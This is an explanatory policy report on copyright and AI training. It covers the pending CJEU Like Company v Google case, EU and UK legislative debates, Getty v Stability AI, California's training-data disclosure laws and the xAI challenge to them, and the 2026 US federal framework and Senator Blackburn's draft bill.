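The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what Article 4 covers, and its first case about generative AI was still pending in early December 2026. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google, alleging that Google had used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot's language models and had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court hearing the case referred it to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU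 to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were whether training a model on press articles falls within the publisher's exclusive right of reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it. The other two were about the chatbot's answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general proposes a solution to the judges, who often agree but do not have to. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the opinion advises the Court to refuse the training questions as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. It also says that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the special EU right for press publishers covers.

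Szpunar addressed training anyway, for completeness, and took the view that it involves acts of reproduction that the mining exception generally permits. Szpunar also checked this view against the "three-step test", which limits every exception in the directive: an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The last two steps resemble the American question about harm to the market, and a publisher could argue that a flood of machine-written articles fails both. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concluded that the test did not call for a different reading of the exception, but warned that some views on the hypothetical questions were only provisional.

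If the judges adopt this view, European authors will be able to resist training mainly by showing that the developer lacked lawful access or that they had validly objected. An author who could show neither would have little to sue over. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice and refuse to answer the questions, the issue will remain open until another case raises it. Until then, the opinion will give developers persuasive but not binding support.

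The opinion was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can look up news articles on the web while answering a question, and Szpunar thought reusing them could infringe the publisher's right. It matters whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It also matters whether the answer only reports the facts or repeats the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

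Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described the opinion as a setback for the company. That is fair for the chatbot's answers, but on training Google got most of what a developer could want. Publishers would therefore have a stronger claim to payment for articles that a chatbot repeats than for articles used to train a model, and the licensing market was already moving in that direction.

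Thibault Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) objects to the opinion's economics, counting 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. The criticism also applies to opt-outs, because a right to object is worth money only if the owner is in a position to use it. A newspaper that depends on a technology company for readers may not dare to block its crawlers. The dispute over Meta's terms shows that this worry is realistic.

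### The pressure for new legislation

The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics without funding from interested parties, concluded that the 2019 directive and the AI Act together left legal uncertainties over generative AI. On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted to call for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Parliament cannot start the legislative process itself, because new EU laws normally begin with a proposal from the Commission.

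Before a meeting of culture ministers in November, Germany and ten other member states, including Spain, Poland and Denmark, submitted a note asking the Commission to present a legislative proposal "as soon as possible", according to Copyhype. By 20 November, the second day of the meeting, the note had fifteen supporters. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, says France was among them and credits the German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, with driving the initiative.

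On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries, again led by Germany, had called for copyright rules to be revised so that AI companies have to pay creators. The number may be smaller because this was a separate appeal with a more specific demand. The difference could matter because an EU copyright law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, as well as the Parliament's approval. Fifteen governments would just meet the required number of states, but asking for a proposal does not commit any of them to vote for the text the Commission writes.

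The EU could create a duty to pay by replacing the opt-out with an opt-in, which is close to what the Human Artistry Campaign's founding principles require. Or it could keep the exception and attach a compulsory fee, which would pay even authors who never objected but would not let them refuse the use of their work. Many creators would welcome the money, but a fee fixed by law is not the "free market licensing" that the campaign asked for in January. It would also bring back the problem of dividing a payment among the owners of billions of works.

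Developers who want to keep the exception can cite Recital 18, where lawmakers presented Article 4 as a way to give companies legal certainty and encourage private-sector innovation. Google made a similar point to the American government in 2025. An opt-in would also bring the difficulties of licensing the whole web, described earlier, which a small European company would find harder to overcome than Google would. If Recital 106 turned out to be weak, a stricter rule might mainly burden companies that train in Europe, while foreign competitors sold models trained under looser laws.

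The developers' case is weaker for novels and commercial recordings, whose owners often already sell licences. A revised directive could treat such works differently from the rest of the web, but lawmakers would then have to decide which group blogs and amateur photographs belong in.

Developers are not entirely happy with the present rule either. OpenAI complained in 2025 that the opt-out is unpredictable, and the complaint has some basis, since a company can't be sure whether a sentence in a website's terms counts as machine-readable. Authors and developers would both benefit from an agreed signal that crawlers could read reliably. But if the signal worked well, more copyright owners would probably use it, leaving developers less material to take for free.

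## The United Kingdom's plan for an opt-out and its retreat

In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out much like the EU's. Fifteen months later it withdrew its support for the idea without choosing a replacement.

The United Kingdom left the EU before the 2019 directive's deadline and never adopted Article 4. Its mining exception covers only non-commercial research, and British law has no broad fair use rule. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial chatbot therefore generally needs permission, although some developers argue that an exception for temporary copies protects them. After a consultation in 2021, a previous government decided on an exception for commercial mining that copyright holders could not opt out of, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), but it never passed the law.

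### The four options

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, set out four options. Ministers wanted copyright owners to have control over their work and a chance to be paid, developers to have lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone to know more about what models are trained on. The last column of the table, taken from the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), shows how people who responded through its website were split.

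| Option | What it would do | Ministers' view in 2024 | Share of online responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Would prolong the legal uncertainty | 7% |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases, even for models trained abroad and offered in Britain | Would make Britain less attractive for AI development | 88% |
| 2 | Allow mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Would deny owners control and payment | 0.5% |
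| 3 | Allow mining unless the owner objects, with transparency duties for developers | Preferred | 3% |

Like Article 4, option 3 covered commercial use and applied to works that developers could lawfully access, unless the owners had objected in machine-readable form. An objection from any one owner would have been enough, so a songwriter who still owned the lyrics could have kept a song out of training even if the record label was willing to allow it. But ministers acknowledged that the company holding the rights would often make that decision instead of the creator. They promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures and admitted that the existing tools for objecting had serious limits.

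### The technology sector's case for an exception

Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, so British authors have no claim under British law over that training. On this view, the strict rule sends investment abroad and does little for authors. An exception could bring some of the training to Britain, with duties to respect objections and disclose sources.

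The Startup Coalition, a trade group, said many British start-ups adapt existing models to particular tasks, for example by training one further on legislation and court rulings to help lawyers with research. A start-up that does this copies the training material in Britain and, unlike a large company, can't easily move the work overseas. Universities and other researchers also wanted more freedom to use AI.

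TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary on the leading British case, adds that an exception might even help copyright owners to sue, because if more companies trained in Britain, more of their copying would fall under the jurisdiction of British courts. Under option 3, this would help only owners who had opted out, since the others would have no grounds to sue.

The case for an exception relies too heavily on copyright determining where companies train. Computing power, energy costs and other regulation matter too, and an exception would not lower British electricity prices. The start-up argument is stronger, but adapting a model usually takes a smaller, more specialised dataset, which is easier to license than the whole web. Some in the AI and research sectors also thought option 3 was too strict to compete with other countries' rules. The government therefore risked angering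 authors with an exception that might not attract developers.

Ministers pointed out that the creative industries contribute £124.8 billion a year to the economy, and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points. Neither figure measures how much a copyright exception would add or cost.

### Why British artists opposed an opt-out

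American artists demanded a right to opt out a year after British artists had fought against one, but the two groups started from different rules. In Britain, the opt-out would have replaced a rule requiring prior permission, so a photographer with 20,000 pictures online who never heard about the change would have lost that protection for all of them.

The Human Artistry Campaign asked for an opt-out as a safeguard on top of licensing in the United States, where courts may decide that training is fair use. British artists already had the right, in theory, to refuse the use of their work for training, and option 3 would have required them to act to keep it. Many in the creative industries also told the government that an opt-out would be impractical and that an exception would let AI learn from their work and then compete with them.

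### The responses and the silent album

The government received 11,520 responses, of which 10,110 came through its website and the rest by email. Roughly 8,900 of the online responses supported compulsory licensing, and roughly 300 supported the government's plan. About 80 officials read the responses, after ministers promised not to use AI for this.

These figures don't measure public opinion, because creators and their organisations had a strong reason to respond, and more than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested groups had circulated. They do show that the government had failed to win over the people whose work its plan covered. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred option 2 or 3. When officials later included preferences expressed by email, support for leaving the law unchanged rose to 10 per cent, partly because some creators thought existing copyright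 law was good enough if enforced.

More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, protested by releasing an album of silence. Its 12 tracks, each about four minutes long, represented the empty studios and concert halls the musicians expected the exception to cause. The track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) names the organiser as Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from the AI developer Stability AI over its position on fair use.

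### The Lords, the Commons and the 2025 Act

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering a wide-ranging data bill, and members of the House of Lords pressed for it to require AI developers to disclose what they had used for training. The government, which had a majority in the Commons, did not want to settle the matter in that bill. Both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill becomes law, and Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* describes a "protracted" exchange of copyright amendments between them.

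They settled on requiring more research, as Wiggin's *AI and copyright* explains. Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required an economic assessment of all four options, including their effects on individuals and small businesses. Section 136 required a report with proposals on technical tools, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, covering models developed abroad as well as in Britain. Both were due by 18 March 2026. Section 137 required a progress statement in the meantime, which the government published on 15 December 2025.

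The Lords had secured a deadline and a list of questions that ministers had to address. But these sections of the Act placed duties on the government, not on AI companies, so they gave authors no new way to find out whether a developer had copied a particular book.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of collecting millions of its pictures without payment to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled on the case on 4 November 2025. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the decision the first major British ruling on how copyright applies to developing and releasing a generative model.

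The court did not decide whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes copyright. Getty withdrew that claim at the very end of the case, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had the court's order state that she had not ruled on it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The training had probably taken place in the United States. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says problems of jurisdiction and evidence left the judge with a very narrow role.

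Getty also made a claim that did not depend on where the training happened. British law forbids people from importing or dealing in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article from abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule plainly covers pirated DVDs, and Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion.

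The judge accepted that a trained model could be an "article", even if it came from abroad. But she held that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce the work, and found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Getty therefore lost the claim, though it won limited findings of trade mark infringement.

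The ruling lets a company copy British photographs in another country and offer the resulting model in Britain without infringing British copyright, provided the model contains no copies. A regional court in Munich found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, treating the lyrics in its output as evidence. A British claimant with similar evidence that a model contains copies might succeed where Getty failed.

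Getty got permission to appeal on copyright, but Stability did not get permission to appeal on trade marks. Popple and Acton (2026) explain that the appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" and will not reopen whether Stable Diffusion stores the pictures. Getty therefore has to argue that a model can be an infringing copy because of how a company made it, even if it contains none of the pictures. If Getty succeeds, companies could need licences before offering many foreign-trained models in Britain, which would move the law some way towards option 1 without a new Act.

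Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether commercial AI training in Britain needs a licence, because Getty withdrew its claim over the training itself.

### The report of March 2026

The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, alongside the economic assessment. It said a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but ministers did not choose a new preferred option. They would not change copyright law until they were confident a reform would meet their aims. Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that none of the four options would go ahead for the time being, while Osborne Clarke points out that all of them remained available.

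The economic evidence was too weak to settle the choice. The government did not know whether reform would attract much AI investment or how much the country would gain from it. It was also unsure how an exception would affect licensing, because most training would probably still happen in the countries with the most permissive laws. That uncertainty weakens the case for an exception, but it also makes it hard to know how much authors would earn from a stricter British rule.

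Ministers wanted to see how the American lawsuits, the EU's transparency rules and the licensing market developed. In the meantime, they proposed working with industry on good practice in disclosing training data. They would not yet require disclosure, and they would not intervene in licensing. They also proposed ending copyright protection for works generated entirely by computer and considering new rights against digital replicas.

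Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* gives a less flattering view in its title. In 2024 ministers wrote that the status quo "cannot continue" and that waiting for court cases would not provide certainty in time, but by March 2026 they were doing just that. Waiting was still easier to defend than passing an exception whose benefits they could not demonstrate, but it left British creators with rights that were hard to enforce against companies training AI models abroad.

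### What the government has done since

More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition on Parliament's website for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at good practice on disclosure, which falls well short of a legal duty. It would do this as part of a review of creators' control over their work that it had announced in March.

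By autumn, after a reorganisation of government, it was unclear which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October to ask. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, planned for the summer, would begin, whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated material would still deliver an interim report that autumn, and when the government would publish its review of creators' control. She requested answers by 30 October. Seven months after the report, ministers had not yet said what regulation they intended.

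### Did British musicians "help defeat" the plan?

Before the American campaign's launch, the Writers Guild of Ireland carried a notice saying that British musicians had "helped defeat a similar move in the U.K." This claim was premature, because the government said in December 2025 that it was still considering all the options. It withdrew its support for the opt-out only in March 2026, about two months after the American launch.

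The public record suggests that the musicians helped. The government gave "the strong views from the consultation" as one reason for changing its position, and Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders. But ministers also cited weak evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' rules. Thousands of other respondents, members of the Lords and developers who found option 3 too strict added to the pressure, and nobody can separate the silent album's effect from the rest.

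The word "similar" also overstates the likeness. The American notice warned of proposals to exempt AI training from copyright, whereas the British plan would have let owners refuse and imposed transparency duties. The defeat was not final either, since the government left all its options open. Australia's government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025, but a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked plan for an opt-out there.

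## State laws on training data after the executive order

Since 1 January 2026, California has required AI developers to describe their training data in general terms. British ministers have put off a legal duty to disclose such data. States cannot require licences for training, because section 301 of the Copyright Act reserves copyright to federal law. They can still require developers to describe their data or to tell an owner whether they used a particular work, and they can protect people's voices and faces from imitation. A California bill that would have let owners ask about their own works stalled in the state Senate in August 2026.

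### California's AB 2013

Assembly Bill 2013, now California's Civil Code section 3111, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians or substantially change one. It covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, only for flying aircraft, or only by federal agencies for defence.

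The law also applies to companies that adapt someone else's model. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that retraining or fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. A start-up that adapts one of Meta's models by training it on legal documents may therefore have to publish a summary. There is no exemption for small companies, or for models that anyone can download, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

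The documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. Four of them could help an artist: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the developer collected the data. The others include the amount and type of data, any cleaning, and the use of personal information or synthetic data. The law does not require developers to list works, authors or web addresses, or to answer questions.

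An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), required developers to disclose "sample values" (examples of the data itself) and the dates they first and last used each dataset. The final law requires only general types of data and the date of first use. A few samples would rarely have included a particular artist's picture, but they could have shown what sort of collection a developer was using.

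AB 2013 was mainly a consumer law. Its author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, wanted people to be able to compare AI systems and decide which to trust. Copyright was a secondary concern, although the Concept Art Association, an artists' group, supported the bill. Opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which warned that the law would expose companies' business strategies and that the phrase "but not be limited to" left them unsure what to publish. Both objections later came up again in court.

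The law sets no penalties. According to a legislative analysis cited by Perkins Coie, the state was expected to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Under that statute, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but a private person can sue only after losing money or property. An illustrator would struggle to show that a vague summary had caused such a loss, so enforcement depends largely on the state. Popular AI reported that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

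### What an illustrator can learn from OpenAI's summary

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on a personal website in 2019 and wants to know whether OpenAI trained on it. The table compares the parts of the law most relevant to that question with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and covers the company's systems together.

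| What the law asks about | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data |
| Amount and type | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licence | Some data comes through partnerships, with no statement of what OpenAI bought or licensed |
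| Period of collection | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| First use | 2021 |

The illustrator learns that OpenAI has used images and was already collecting data when the drawing went online, so OpenAI may have trained on the drawing. But the summary would be equally accurate if OpenAI had never visited the website.

The names of datasets would have been much more useful. Many artists used a search site called Have I Been Trained to discover that their pictures were in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images. This was possible because developers of image generators had said that they used LAION's data. Artists can't do the same search when a company describes its source only as "publicly available data".

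Anthropic's summary is longer, but Goodwin found that it doesn't name any datasets either. In it, Anthropic says it collects public material with a general web crawler and that some of this material may be subject to other people's rights. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the document falls short of even the law's minimum. The summary gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", though Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. It refers readers to documents about individual models for the collection dates, but Johnston did not find the dates in the one for Claude Opus 4.7.

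Johnston also points out that the summary does not mention the pirated book libraries in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, so authors had already learned more from that case than from the company's disclosure under AB 2013. Johnston still thought Anthropic's summary might be the best of those published. California could decide that such summaries are inadequate, but developers could reasonably argue that the law requires only a "high-level" summary, and the state has not issued guidance on how much detail they must provide.

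### The bill that would have let owners ask

AB 412 would have given the illustrator a more direct way to find out whether a developer had used their work. The June 2026 version would have required developers to document the copyrighted material they trained on and provide a process for owners to check whether it included their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to a transcript CalMatters published. That limit made the bill less likely to conflict with section 301.

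OpenAI opposed California's copyright transparency bill. In December 2025, its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told state lawmakers that AI companies were working more closely with copyright holders and cited the company's contract with the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The Associated Press already knows that OpenAI has its articles, but the bill was for copyright owners without a contract, who usually can't find out whether an AI company has their work.

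The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a better objection in a letter of 1 June. It argued that the cost of complying would favour large companies, which could at least try to comply (EFF, 2026). No database lists every protected work, so a small developer with millions of web pages could not easily identify all the owners. A narrower duty to search for a work that its owner supplied would cost less, although finding edited or partial copies would still take effort.

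EFF also said that copyright owners face no significant barriers to suing, and counted more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. A lawsuit can force a developer to open its records, but the owner must first pay a lawyer and have enough evidence to sue. A publisher or a large group of authors can realistically do this, but it is a considerable barrier for an illustrator who doesn't know whether a company copied their work.

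AB 412 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026 by 6 to 2 and 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, then held it on 13 August, according to the status record for the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). The session ended that month without a vote by the full Senate, so supporters will need a new bill.

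### Laws on voices and likenesses

States have gone further in protecting performers from digital replicas. Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and gives people rights over their voices, including simulations of them. A singer can sue someone who releases an unauthorised imitation or distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce one. A record label with an exclusive contract can also sue on the singer's behalf.

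Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce certain contract terms that would let a digital replica do work a performer would otherwise have done in person. In California, such a term may be unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering digital replicas. This protects actors who signed broad contracts before anyone expected AI replicas. California also restricts replicas of dead performers, and Illinois has extended its likeness law to cover digital replicas.

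Replica laws such as the ELVIS Act mostly deal with the finished imitation. Suppose a developer trains a music generator on a Nashville singer's recordings, and the generator writes country songs in voices that resemble nobody. The ELVIS Act would probably give the singer no claim, since the songs don't imitate the singer and the tool has a broader purpose than imitation. The singer would have to rely on copyright, which would help only if the singer owned the recordings or songs. Replica laws therefore support the Human Artistry Campaign's principle of consent for voices and likenesses, but do little for its demand that developers license training material.

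### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted its own summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that the law could require it to disclose more. It asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company during the case.

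Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that xAI had a right to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, but he found none of xAI's three constitutional claims likely to succeed.

One of xAI's claims rested on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. xAI said that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that publication would destroy that value. Bernal agreed that datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI had not said what made its own datasets or cleaning methods special. Instead, it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency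 Law* (2026).

xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. An open-ended list, in his view, could still give fair warning of what the law requires.

The free speech claim was the strongest. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply tests of different strictness, and the choice of test could decide the case:

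| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| A more relaxed test for factual disclosures | A legitimate purpose and no undue burden on speech | California and its supporters |

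Bernal thought a law that compels a company to address the public would normally face strict scrutiny. But he found the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had claimed the state's real aim was to expose "implicit and explicit biases" in training data. The judge traced that phrase to a letter from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and found no such aim in the law itself. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since there was little evidence yet on whether the law goes further than necessary.

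xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In its later filings it argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

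California's reply helps the law in court but could make it less useful to artists. If general descriptions are enough, developers can keep most of their secrets, but artists learn little. Requiring the names of datasets would give artists something they can search, but it would also strengthen xAI's arguments about secrecy and burden. Popular AI reported that at the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in effect.

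Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech largely because they inform people who might use the product. A law such as AB 412 would instead serve copyright owners, many of whom may never use the product, so a state would need a different justification for making developers answer them.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in support of California. The brief argued that accurate product information helps the public and should be subject to a relaxed legal test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose safety information. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to those laws.

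### How federal agencies carried out the December order

The December order's clause on unconstitutional disclosure requirements could apply to AB 2013 under the same free speech argument, although no court has found the law unconstitutional. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) named AB 2013 as a likely target a week after Trump signed the order.

Commerce's evaluation was due on 11 March 2026, one week after Bernal's ruling. Listing AB 2013 in the evaluation would not suspend the law, but it could cost California some broadband money. The state could challenge that loss in court.

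The Federal Communications Commission's task may matter more for disclosure, because a federal reporting standard could displace AB 2013 if the commission has the legal authority to adopt one. But even if Commerce published its list on 11 March, the commission would have had until 9 June to open a proceeding. It would then have to take public comments and adopt a rule before it could try to override any state law.

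The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement, also due on 11 March, is less relevant to training data because it concerns laws that affect a model's outputs, which AB 2013 does not regulate.

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in a memo of 9 January, a day before the deadline, according to S&P Global. xAI had already filed its case against AB 2013. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that the company also sued Colorado on 9 April over that state's AI law. Companies can bring such cases without waiting for the government, and they are better placed than the government to show how a law affects them.

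In a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws, the administration again singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The law gave creators no information about training.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) says the Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Like the ELVIS Act, Minnesota's law restricts AI tools that imitate real people. But it covers sexual images, and the filing does not show that the Department would oppose a law protecting singers' voices.

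## The White House framework of March 2026 and the bills in Congress

The December order required two presidential advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws. The White House published the resulting *National Policy Framework* (2026), or the March framework, on 20 March 2026. It is a list of requests to Congress on seven subjects, including copyright and the power of states to regulate AI, and changes no law by itself.

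### The copyright recommendations

The administration sided with the developers, writing that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but it acknowledged that others disagree and said the courts should settle the matter. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use.

AI companies got much of the official statement on fair use that Meta and AI Progress had requested in 2025, though it does not bind judges. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Justice Department presented the same view to a court in September in support of OpenAI. But the administration did not propose the copyright exemption that some of the campaign's supporters had warned about. Its advice that Congress stay out of the fair use question applies both to bills that would exempt developers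 and to bills that would require licences.

On licensing, the administration suggested that Congress let rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers" without antitrust liability, but said the law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". The exemption would let novelists agree on a minimum price, which antitrust law would otherwise probably treat as price-fixing. A developer could still turn them down, buy and scan printed copies, and argue fair use. The exemption would help novelists much more if the courts ruled against developers on fair use.

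The administration also asked Congress to consider a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other protected expression. Lastly, it asked Congress to follow the court cases and consider whether creators need further protection, which leaves room for a copyright bill later.

Of the campaign's three demands, the framework gives licensing the most support, but it favours making licences easier to sell together, not requiring anyone to buy them. It offers little on enforcement. The introduction to the copyright recommendations says creators should be protected from AI outputs that infringe their work, but the framework does not propose making developers disclose what they trained on. It does not mention an opt-out, and a statutory one would be hard to reconcile with the request that Congress leave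 the fair use question alone.

### What states could still do

In the framework, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and set one national standard. It wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It also said states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers when someone else uses a model to break the law.

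States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep their rules on data-centre zoning and on their own use of AI. The December order had already promised exceptions for child safety and state use of AI. Neither document has an exception for training-data disclosure or performers' likenesses.

California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, would be at risk because it is about how companies build models. The state could reply that it is a consumer protection law, as its author presented it. That might not be enough, because the exception is for "laws of general applicability" and AB 2013 applies only to AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the phrase is supposed to mean laws that don't single out AI, but that experts agree on very little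 beyond that.

Likeness laws have a better chance of surviving. The Recording Academy thought the exception for traditional state powers could preserve such laws in Tennessee, Illinois and California. That seems right for claims against someone who releases a fake recording. But Tennessee's ELVIS Act also allows claims against people who distribute tools meant mainly for making imitations, and a developer could argue that this penalizes it for what its users do.

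### Senator Blackburn's rival draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn released her own plan, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March, two days before the framework. She presented the nearly 300-page draft as a way to turn the December order into law. Its copyright provisions were close to the opposite of what the administration recommended.

Blackburn's draft bill, whose full title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act so that copying or processing copyrighted works without permission to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". A developer that trained on a novel could no longer defend itself by arguing that its purpose was transformative or that the novelist had lost no sales. The clause has no exception for research, so a university training a small model on old magazines could not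 rely on fair use either. This makes it stricter than EU law, which lets research organisations mine works even if the owner objects.

The draft also covers models built from other models, which the Human Artistry Campaign had addressed in its founding principles. One common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The draft would treat the new model as containing the copyrighted works used to train the old one unless the new model's developer proved otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". A start-up would find that difficult if the older model's maker had published only a vague summary of its training data.

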